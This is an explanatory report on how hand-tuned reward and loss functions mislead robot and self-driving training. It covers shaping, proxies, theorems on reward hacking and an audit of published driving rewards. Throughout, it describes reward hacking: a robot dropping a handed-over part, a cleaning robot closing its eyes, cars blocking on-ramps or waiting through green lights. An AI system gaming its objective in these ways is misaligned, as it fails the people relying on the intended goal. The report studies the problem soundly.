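# Hand-Tuned Reward and Loss Functions and the Flaws They Cause in Deployed Systems

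## Reward functions, loss functions and how people tune them

Engineers build most modern AI systems by optimisation. They write a formula that scores how well the system is doing, rather than rules for steering a car or moving a robot's arm. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the system to improve the score. This score, which training maximises or minimises, is called the objective. People usually hand-tune the objective, which means they adjust what goes into it and how much each part counts until the trained system looks right.

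Such an objective can be wrong even when its arithmetic is correct. It is misspecified if it ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, judged by the intended goal. The intended goal is what the designers and the people affected want from the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose engineers translate "drive safely" into "always give way". The car may never make a turn at a busy junction.

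### Losses, rewards and weighted sums

The two main kinds of objective are loss functions and reward functions. A loss function scores how wrong a prediction is, and training minimises its average over a large set of examples. For an image classifier, the loss is small when the system gives a high probability to the right label. Imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded human behaviour, also uses a loss. For a driving system, this is typically the distance between the path it proposes and the path the human drove.

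A reward function gives a learner a score at each step of some activity, and the learner's training maximises the sum. This is reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory page on the subject, sets out its vocabulary. A policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each situation. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, such as one drive. The return is the sum of the rewards over that run:

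G = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Engineers often make later rewards count for less by choosing a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. Because most tasks involve chance, training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories that a policy produces. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

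What does a reward function look like in practice? Mostly it is a weighted sum of things that a sensor or a simulator can measure:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a measurement, such as speed or distance, and each w is a weight that somebody chose. The published table for the humanoid robot controller *OIL* (2026) has eight terms, with weights that include 1.0 for having the hand near its target, 0.2 for keeping the object on its intended path, 0.1 for smooth movement and a deduction of 0.5 for undesired contact. *HLO-AMP* (2026), another humanoid controller, has eleven terms, with weights from 10 down to 0.0005. The smallest weight applies to the square of the joint torque, which can be a large number. The weights alone therefore do not show which terms matter most, because that also depends on the units. One of the eleven terms penalises contact force on any part of the robot, but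 only above 6,000 newtons, about the weight of 600 kilograms.

### One weight, two handovers

A small example shows how much can hang on a single weight. A robot arm passes a machine part to a worker. Following Ortenzi, Cosgun and Pardi (2020), in *Object Handovers*, the physical exchange starts when the receiver first touches the object and ends when the giver fully lets go. The designer wants it to be quick, gentle and smooth, and so deducts points at every step for the time that passes, for the contact force F between arm and person, and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. With Δt for the length of a step:

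r = −(10 + w·F + 0.5·jerk) × Δt

The weight on force, w, has not been chosen yet. These possible trajectories use invented numbers. The brisk handover takes half a second at an average force of 30 newtons, and the gentle one takes a second and a half at an average of 4 newtons.

| Trajectory | Time (s) | Force summed over time (N·s) | Jerk summed over time (m/s²) | Return if w = 0.5 | Return if w = 1 |
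|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.5 | 15 | 8 | −16.5 | −24.0 |
| Gentle | 1.5 | 6 | 3 | −19.5 | −22.5 |
| Dropped | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −3.0 | −3.5 |

The brisk handover beats the gentle one when w is 0.5 and loses to it when w is 1, with a tie at about 0.83. Training would push the arm towards the brisk style if the designer set w below that value and towards the gentle style if they set it above, and the formula doesn't show which choice is right.

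People's preferences also vary with the situation. In *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016) had people rate a robot that handed them a water bottle. When the receiver approached slowly, good handovers took between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds, and speed within that range made little difference to the ratings. The handovers they disliked took one or two seconds because the robot did not release the bottle. When the receiver was moving fast, people strongly preferred the quicker handovers. The study used one object and a handful of people, but it shows that the best weights for one situation need not be the best for another.

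The third row of the table shows a worse problem. The arm opens its gripper as soon as the worker's fingers brush the part, and the part falls on the floor. This takes almost no time or force, so it gets the best return at either weight. Scoring highly on the written reward while failing the intended goal is called reward hacking, and the designer made it likely here by not rewarding the arm for getting the part into the worker's hand. Real handover robots also drop things, with or without a learned reward. In the experiments in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover* (2026), a robot that released its grip at a fixed force threshold let go of a toothbrush and a pill box too early. It also held on to bulky, heavy objects after the person had grasped them, and the same participants complained about both problems.

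### Shaping, proxies and the tuning loop

The repair seems easy. A bonus of 50 points if the worker has a firm grip when the arm lets go moves the drop to last place, without changing how the brisk and gentle handovers compare. One might then ask why the designer needs the other terms, when a reward of one point for success and zero otherwise would come closer to the goal.

Such a reward is too rare a signal to learn from. An untrained arm moves more or less at random and almost never completes a handover, so nearly every trajectory scores zero, whether it came close or failed completely. In driving, the feedback also comes late, because much of a drive's quality depends on whether the car arrives. Designers therefore add rewards that hint at how to behave, which is called reward shaping. *CoorDex* (2026), a project on humanoid robots that walk and grasp, uses a typical set for picking up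 a bottle: up to 50 points for bringing the hand close, 15 for touching with the fingertips, 100 for holding on, and minus 10 for falling over. Its designers also switched some rewards off until the robot was in contact with the object, so that it could not exploit them without touching anything.

Shaping makes it harder to tell what the objective is. In principle, a true reward measures the outcome, and a shaping reward added to it only speeds up learning. Knox and colleagues point out that in driving the boundary between the two is often unclear, because no one has written down the true reward.

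Most terms are also proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the intended goal. Low jerk stands in for comfort, and low contact force for not hurting anyone. A proxy is usually a sensible choice because the goal itself is unavailable or difficult to measure, and it works as long as the two stay correlated. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) considers a robot that brings someone a cup of water. Engineers have written rewards for this kind of task as a single signal for success and as a series of signals that guide the robot through its stages. Neither is guaranteed to match what they want, and the robot may learn to carry the cup over and then drop it.

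Designers usually tune reward functions by trial and error. They write one, train a policy on it, watch what the policy does, change the weights and train again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program and the University of Edinburgh, describes this loop, which the field jokingly calls "graduate student descent". The process is laborious. In a study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners without special help adjusted the eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander about 50 times each. Language models can now write and revise reward functions, which saves labour, but the loop is the same, and most of the resulting functions are still weighted sums whose coefficients change from round to round. It is also hard to judge a reward function by reading it. In one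 round shown in *A Bird's-Eye View*, a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot that had to press a button. All eight passed the automatic checks, but the policies they produced ranged from one that succeeded 89% of the time to one that never did.

Not every task is so sensitive to the choice of weights. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, a 2025 study of simulated arm movements, found that varying the weight on distance by a factor of a thousand made hardly any difference, as long as the reward contained no penalty for effort. With such a penalty, too large a weight on effort made the simulated arm fail at the task. A designer therefore cannot count on an objective that tolerates a wide range of weights.

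The loop's larger weakness is that it depends on somebody noticing the flaw. A designer will quickly change the reward function of a robot that falls over, but may miss that a robot presses too hard, because force does not show on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a test in which two of its authors watched recordings of trained policies and rated whether they had done the task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark's own score was 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but 0.36 on simulated care tasks, such as scratching a patient's arm. Knox and colleagues add that a reward function tuned by eye suits the conditions in which the designer watched it, including the learning algorithm and the length of training, and may produce different behavior when those change.

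### Testing without correct answers

For many systems, a good test would catch what the designer missed. The image classifier's engineers, for example, set aside thousands of photographs that people have labelled, keep them out of training, and count how often the classifier's answer matches the label. These photographs form a ground-truth test set, a set of held-out cases with known correct answers. People chose the labels by looking at the pictures, independently of the loss function, so if a badly chosen loss produces a classifier that confuses cats with foxes, those errors will lower its score.

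Driving has nothing equivalent, and neither does shared work with a robot. At a junction, a driver can go now or wait for the next gap, and both may be fine, but a recording shows only the one the human chose. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a path that differs from the recording may be safer or more natural than the human's, yet a test based on distance from the recording still penalises it. Other people also react to what the car does. A recording shows what a cyclist did when the car slowed down, but not what the cyclist would have done had the car kept going.

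It is also unclear who should decide what counts as correct. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and the weight each deserves may differ by region. In 2021 they had found no research on how to measure how well a driving objective serves these interests, and in 2023 Shen and colleagues still listed such a measure as an open problem. Muslimani and colleagues test a partial answer, a coefficient between −1 and 1 for how well a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with an expert's, but this approach assumes that everyone accepts the expert's ranking.

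Finally, serious harm is too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. If a car causes a grave crash once in a million kilometres on average, a test of 100,000 kilometres will include no such crash about nine times in ten. A car ten times as dangerous will still complete the same test without a grave crash more than a third of the time.

So engineers test such systems against another formula, which adds up terms such as collisions, progress and comfort using weights that somebody chose. A prominent example is the PDM Score, which people use both to rank driving planners and to train them. Guan and colleagues recommend describing scores of this type as proxy evidence. The test may share the objective's errors. For example, if the designer of the handover robot also graded it on time, force and jerk, the robot that drops every part would get the top score.

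Whatever the score, the test can be open-loop or closed-loop. An open-loop test scores a plan against recorded events, which do not respond to the plan. It takes few resources and is repeatable, but it cannot register how small errors accumulate, how other road users respond or whether the system recovers from a mistake. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists all three among the blind spots of open-loop testing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that NAVSIM, the benchmark behind the PDM Score, scores plans for safety in a simulation whose traffic does not react, so NAVSIM is open-loop in this sense. A closed-loop test carries out the system's actions and lets them change what the system meets next, on a road or, more often, in a simulator. *CriticalScenes* (2026) points out that a path that looks reasonable beside the recording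 can turn out differently once the system has to replan repeatedly from wherever it ends up.

Closed-loop tests show more than open-loop replays, but they still need a scoring formula. In the experiments for *WorkIng* (2026), a set of driving scenes from highway work zones, two planners' overall driving scores differed by only 0.02 in a reactive simulator. One planner reached its score by driving more aggressively and the other by committing fewer infractions. An open-loop replay could not have revealed this trade-off, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. Whether the two planners are about equally good depends on how people chose to combine progress and infractions in the score.

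### From Goodhart's law to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

The worry is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to learning systems in a form that much later work adopted. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours the bleach down the drain. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may close its eyes. If it is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock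 over a vase in its way, because nothing in its reward depends on the vase.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by cause. Some come from a wrong objective, which can lead to reward hacking or to harmful side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase in its path. Others occur when the objective is right but impractical to evaluate often, so training relies on a simpler proxy, such as checking for visible dirt on the floor instead of having a person inspect it carefully. The rest come from the learning process, when a robot explores dangerously or meets conditions unlike those it trained in.

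Amodei and colleagues argued that failures like the bleach and the vase had general causes, such as goals that the system can observe only in part, and were not just careless mistakes with simple fixes. They thought these causes would create more serious problems as systems grew more capable. They granted that developers could often correct such faults in the simple systems of 2016 as they went along, without much harm, but wrote that even then the faults could often go undetected inside a larger system.

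## What mathematics shows about objectives that only approximate the goal

Amodei and colleagues argued from examples that flawed objectives have general causes. Proofs can settle parts of that argument because a theorem covers every reward function that meets its assumptions. Since 1999, researchers have proved that one form of reward shaping never changes which policies are best, and that almost every proxy allows some reward hacking. Most of these results apply to a simplified world with a finite number of situations and actions, where the current situation and action determine the probability of each next situation.

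### Shaping rewards that cancel out

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it gained reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

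Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a short road with four stops before the goal. Each step costs one point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every step forward. Suppose the bicycle goes three steps forward and three steps back, which makes one lap:

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | One lap |
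|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −1 | −1 | −6 |
| Bonus for approaching | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Bonus for approaching, equal penalty for retreating | +2 | −4 | −6 |

If the designer adds only the bonus, 34 laps earn more than reaching the goal does, and without discounting or a time limit the best policy never reaches it. If the designer also adds the matching penalty, the agent loses six points per lap, the same as with neither term.

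Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each situation s a number φ(s), called its potential, which would typically be higher nearer the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to the next situation s′ is then

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Adding F to any reward function leaves the best policies unchanged.

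To see why, add up the shaping rewards over a run of three steps, discounting as usual:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

The potentials of the situations along the way each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in a telescoping sum, however many steps the run takes. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run can end, −φ(s₀) is all that remains, and it depends only on where the run started. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

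Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may change which policy is best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A simple check for a published reward function, such as one for driving, is therefore whether losing progress subtracts as much reward as making that progress added.

The guarantee is only that shaping preserves the best policies of the original reward, even if that reward is bad. The handover robot in the previous section got its highest return by dropping the part. Adding a potential for bringing the part closer to the worker's hand might help it learn faster, but dropping the part would still earn the highest return. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical theorem also assumes a potential that stays fixed over time, but many current systems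 revise their guidance during training.

The theorem also does not cover what happens during learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid with one opening in a wall or in a strip of lava. The agents could see only the area around them. In 20 runs with a bonus for approaching and no matching penalty, no agent learned the task, and the trained policies looped in almost every test, as the lap sums predict.

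The correct form of shaping caused a different problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential, which rises to zero when a run ends, including when the agent falls into lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Early in training, agents with the wider view died in 53% of episodes, compared with 23% without shaping. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent early in training has not yet learned that. A potential based on the shortest route around obstacles sped up learning on the lava task. These were two toy tasks with ten runs per condition, but the deaths would matter for any robot that learns by acting in the real world.

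### Hackable pairs of rewards

A designer who has only a proxy for the goal needs a different kind of guarantee. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy by one reward could make it worse by another. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the first reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the second. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

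J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. They may still differ, since two policies can score equally under one reward and unequally under the other.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the written reward counts the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, the robot may skip the kitchen, but no set of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward while being worse for the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values those two together twice as much.

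Rough weights can be harmless or harmful in the same way. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a reward of one point per room never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one. But if the kitchen is really worth 3 points instead of 2, the same reward wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

So far the robot has either cleaned a room or left it. Many learning methods train stochastic policies, which choose actions at random with learned probabilities, and these undo the comforting case. Take the reward that forgets only the kitchen, and compare two stochastic policies:

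| Policy | Written reward | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic half the time, and nothing else | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean the attic 40% of the time, and the kitchen always | 0.4 | 1.4 |

The written reward ranks the first policy higher, but the owner would much rather have the second, so an omission that used to be harmless now makes the reward hackable.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Hackable means that some change of policy raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A proxy that is simpler than the true reward will therefore reverse the true order of some policies, unless it gives them all the same return.

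The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the rewards are the weights. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, each reward has a single direction of steepest improvement, which is the same everywhere. When two rewards have different directions, a small step from any point with room to move in every direction can raise one return while lowering the other. Good policies have this room too, so the theorem still holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best. It also holds for policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation.

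The result is different for a finite list of policies, because a slightly changed policy may not be on the list. In this simplified world, the set of all deterministic policies, which never choose at random, is finite. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite list, every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Their proof gradually changes the original reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, and the reward at that point has not reversed any comparison. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. This condition is needed because a reward can rank points on a line only in one order, in the opposite order or as all equal.

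Knowing that some safe proxy exists is of limited help to a designer, because the one they wrote may still be unsafe. An engineer who trains ten policies and releases the best is choosing from a finite list, but the training that produced each policy searched a much larger set.

### What happens to things the objective leaves out

Two rewards count as hackable even if they differ by only a millionth of a point. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much is lost when an objective omits something people value. In its model, the world has several attributes that people value, and limited resources prevent them from having as much as they like of all of them. The objective includes only some of these attributes. A robot keeps changing the world to raise the objective as far as the resource limit allows.

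Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is finite, so the squares of the four numbers may add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. The starting values in this table are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero:

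| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trade is good at first, because cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees enough attention to raise revenue from 1 to about 3.7. As revenue grows, each further point uses up more attention, and by the end the community has lost more than the advertisers gained. The objective rises throughout, so a designer who watches only that number sees nothing wrong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of the example, optimizing each pair of attributes they tried eventually reduced the total value.

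Two theorems generalise this. In the first, if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could trade any remaining amount for more of the attributes in the objective. In the table the lowest value is zero, which limits the damage. The main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. It also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings steadily less benefit for the resources it uses. Under these conditions, optimising the incomplete objective for long enough brings the total value below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough.

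The theorem applies only when the attributes compete for a limited resource, as they often do in driving. A car that scores points for progress, but none for comfort, can save seconds by braking late. In the earlier example from Amodei and colleagues, the robot breaks the vase because walking around it would take longer. An omitted attribute could survive if preserving it took nothing away from the others. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises fully, whereas stopping at the middle row of the table would have given the best result.

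Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes to the model prevents the loss. In the first, the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. This is hard because the robot would have to protect things that nobody has listed. In the second, people regularly revise the objective so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment. Total value then rises as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions.

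That second result is a formal argument for the tuning loop. But the people in the model see the whole state of the world and know what they value in it, while designers who tune by watching videos see only part of that state.

### When the designer is wrong about the world

The results so far assume that a correct reward exists, even if nobody has written it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) question this in *Expectation Alignment*. In their account, designers start from expectations about behaviour, for example that the robot should reach one place and never enter another. Formally, each expectation constrains how often the robot visits some set of situations. Designers then choose a reward by using their own model of how the world works to imagine what the robot would do with it.

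A reward satisfies the designer if every policy they imagine the robot adopting would meet all the expectations in their model. It is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world breaks an expectation. Mechergui and Sreedharan's first theorem is that in some cases every reward that satisfies the designer is misspecified.

The proof is an example in which a robot can press one of two switches, A or B. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The designer believes that A is the safe switch, but it is B. The designer will accept only a reward function that scores pressing A higher, and every such function leads the robot to the unsafe state. A function that scores B higher would produce the behaviour the designer wants, but the designer would reject it as a mistake.

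The example depends on the reward being given only for taking an action in a situation. The robot cannot act in the end states, so it can get no reward there. If the designer could reward the robot for arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work however the switches were wired, as long as the robot could tell where it was. Robots often cannot tell what state they are in. For example, a designer may believe that a certain pull on the gripper means a person is holding the object, and reward the robot for letting go at that point. The robot that let go of the toothbrush too early relied on a similar rule.

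Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a robot should work out the expectations behind a reward and try to meet them, or recognise when it cannot. In their view, the theorem rules out inverse reward design, which searches for a single reward function that fits both the designer's intended setting and the real one.

Most driving and robot policies train in a simulator, which can also be wrong about the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the hackability theorem to the case where the reward is correct but the simulator has the wrong probabilities for what happens next. For the same large sets of stochastic policies as before, the simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order unless its ranking of all policies matches the real one, or all policies are equal in either the simulator or the real world. Restricting the choice to a finite list of policies helps less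 than it did for rewards, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator.

### Possible failures and likely ones

These theorems only show what could happen. Hackability requires just one pair of policies, out of infinitely many, that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. The difference may be tiny, and the learner may never come across either policy. Skalse and colleagues accept this, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts complex policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which are no cause for worry. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

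They also defend the strict definition. Researchers poorly understand how large neural networks train, and a system can stay at a mediocre policy for a long time before suddenly finding one that scores much better. A designer who cannot predict which policies training will reach has reason to want a guarantee that covers all of them. The theorems show that such a guarantee is almost never available, so designers need some other basis for trusting a proxy.

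Theory cannot predict how often real objectives fail. That rate depends on the chance that a particular learner, with a particular starting point and length of training, arrives at a policy whose proxy score is too high, and no theorem gives that chance for an actual car. Theory also doesn't settle how severe the failures are. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage depends on how low an omitted attribute can go, which can only be found by observation. The switches example proves that an impossible case exists, but it does not show that designers often face one. Most of the proofs also assume a finite world, while cars and robot arms move through continuous space and sense only part of it.

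### Conditions under which a proxy is safe

More recent theory asks a question that is closer to practice: how far can one optimise a proxy before large errors become possible? *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* answers it for simulators with what it calls a safe horizon. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces in any one step, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the learner looks no further ahead than

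H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

steps, then no two policies exist that the simulator and the real world rank in opposite orders by more than ε each. Looking ahead here means the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99.

If ε = 1, the most that a single step can earn, a simulator that is wrong by 1% per step has a safe horizon of 11 steps. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, this is just over a second of driving. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps, or about ten seconds. The formula gives the longest horizon that is safe for every simulator with a given error, although a particular simulator may be safe over a much longer one.

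The most useful result for proxy rewards, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), starts from a familiar "base policy", such as ordinary human driving. The proxy and the true reward need only be correlated over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and they may differ by any amount elsewhere. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

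One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is shorter total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when every car drives like a human. But a policy trained on average speed alone learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps remain stuck. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this problem did not show up in the correlation measured under human driving.

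Their theorem limits the damage according to how far a policy departs from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy, and r is the correlation. The departure, χ², uses the ratio of the new policy's probability of taking an action in a given situation to the base policy's. It is the average of that ratio over what the new policy does, minus one. It is zero if the policies behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new policy does things the base policy rarely does. The theorem does not cover a policy that does something the base policy never does.

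Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 0.5. If χ² is 0.25, the true reward improves by at least 0.25. If χ² is 1, the bound falls to about −0.13, so the true reward may have dropped.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty during training for departure from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true reward was −2.28 (in thousands), and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38. Training with the penalty raised it to −1.15, not far from the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward. The result depends on what the penalty measures. In simulations of insulin dosing and of pandemic restrictions, a penalty that compared only the actions chosen in each situation brought no real improvement over the base policy. Giving slightly less insulin looks like a minor change at each dose, but the changes add up to dangerous glucose levels.

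These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, judged by the true reward, which a designer in practice does not have. The theorem has a similar limitation, because calculating the bound requires knowing the correlation, and estimating the correlation requires some independent judgement of how good the base policy's behaviour is. It also does not guarantee that any improvement is possible. A carmaker that starts from human driving can use the theorem to argue that a new policy is no worse on average than human drivers, but only while the car keeps driving much as they do.

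## An audit of reward functions published for self-driving cars

To find out how often people write bad reward functions, Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI collected real ones for self-driving cars and worked out what they reward. The journal Artificial Intelligence published their 2021 article in 2023.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" closely examines ten papers, picked arbitrarily from 19 that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Thirteen of the 19 came from a search of the leading conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, and the other six from respected venues that specialise in driving. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time-step length and the events that end a drive, so the researchers wrote to the other nine teams for the missing details. These details matter because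 a reward of one point per step adds up to ten times as much over the same drive if a step lasts a tenth of a second instead of a full second.

### Eight checks

The audit has eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, and failing any of the other four is a warning that it may have one.

| Check | Example of a failure in driving | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | A penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian | Flaw |
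| Wrong order of preference | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked | Flaw |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | Setting out scores higher than staying parked, even for a car that crashes every two kilometres | Flaw |
| Learnable loophole | The car sits through green lights because waiting at red ones earns points | Flaw |
| Missing attribute | The reward counts progress but not the passengers' experience, so the car brakes and accelerates harshly | Warning |
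| Redundant attribute | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty both count the same damage to the car | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjust the weights until one learning algorithm drives well, then train it for much longer | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the length of a time step | Warning |

A reward function can also include the right attribute but measure it badly. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress and started with the obvious measure, the share of the route that the car has covered. This measure gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway and one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest, but the researchers would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

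### Hints about how to drive

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used reward shaping, two arguably did, and four did not. The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, to overtake, to steer straight or to avoid changing lanes. Each behaviour is usually good, but it is easy to think of situations where it is bad.

Knox and colleagues argue that penalising lane changes is worse than penalising fuel use, although a fuel penalty could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger. Fuel is a real cost, so if the designers weigh it correctly against collisions, a car that gives up some safety to save fuel is still driving better overall. Nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake, so a car that gives up some safety to avoid one gains nothing in return.

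One form of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but designers can rely on this only if they keep the shaping reward separate from the true reward. Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping. None described separating the two rewards or discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe, and only two acknowledged using it. One of those two, about a car-racing game, mentioned a drawback. Its car kept to the middle of the track, where the reward was highest, instead of taking the best line.

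Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes. They suspect that the designers had already removed any through trial and error, since all eight teams that explained how they chose their reward function had adjusted it until the car drove acceptably. Subtler loopholes can survive this process. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, with the reward function of an earlier system called Roach. This function gives the car points at every step for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and collect more points at the next red. Many training runs eventually got past this stage, but their final policies still slowed down more than usual when approaching a green light.

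### A crash or a parked car

To test how each reward function orders outcomes, Knox and colleagues compared two that nearly everyone would rank the same way: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for only nine of the ten reward functions, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth paper's task.

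| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, with the reward from the original CARLA paper | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, starting from imitation of humans | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving along a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Overtaking on a highway | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
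| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(The article prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row, but its own formula and the results it derives from that row correspond to about −2,342.)

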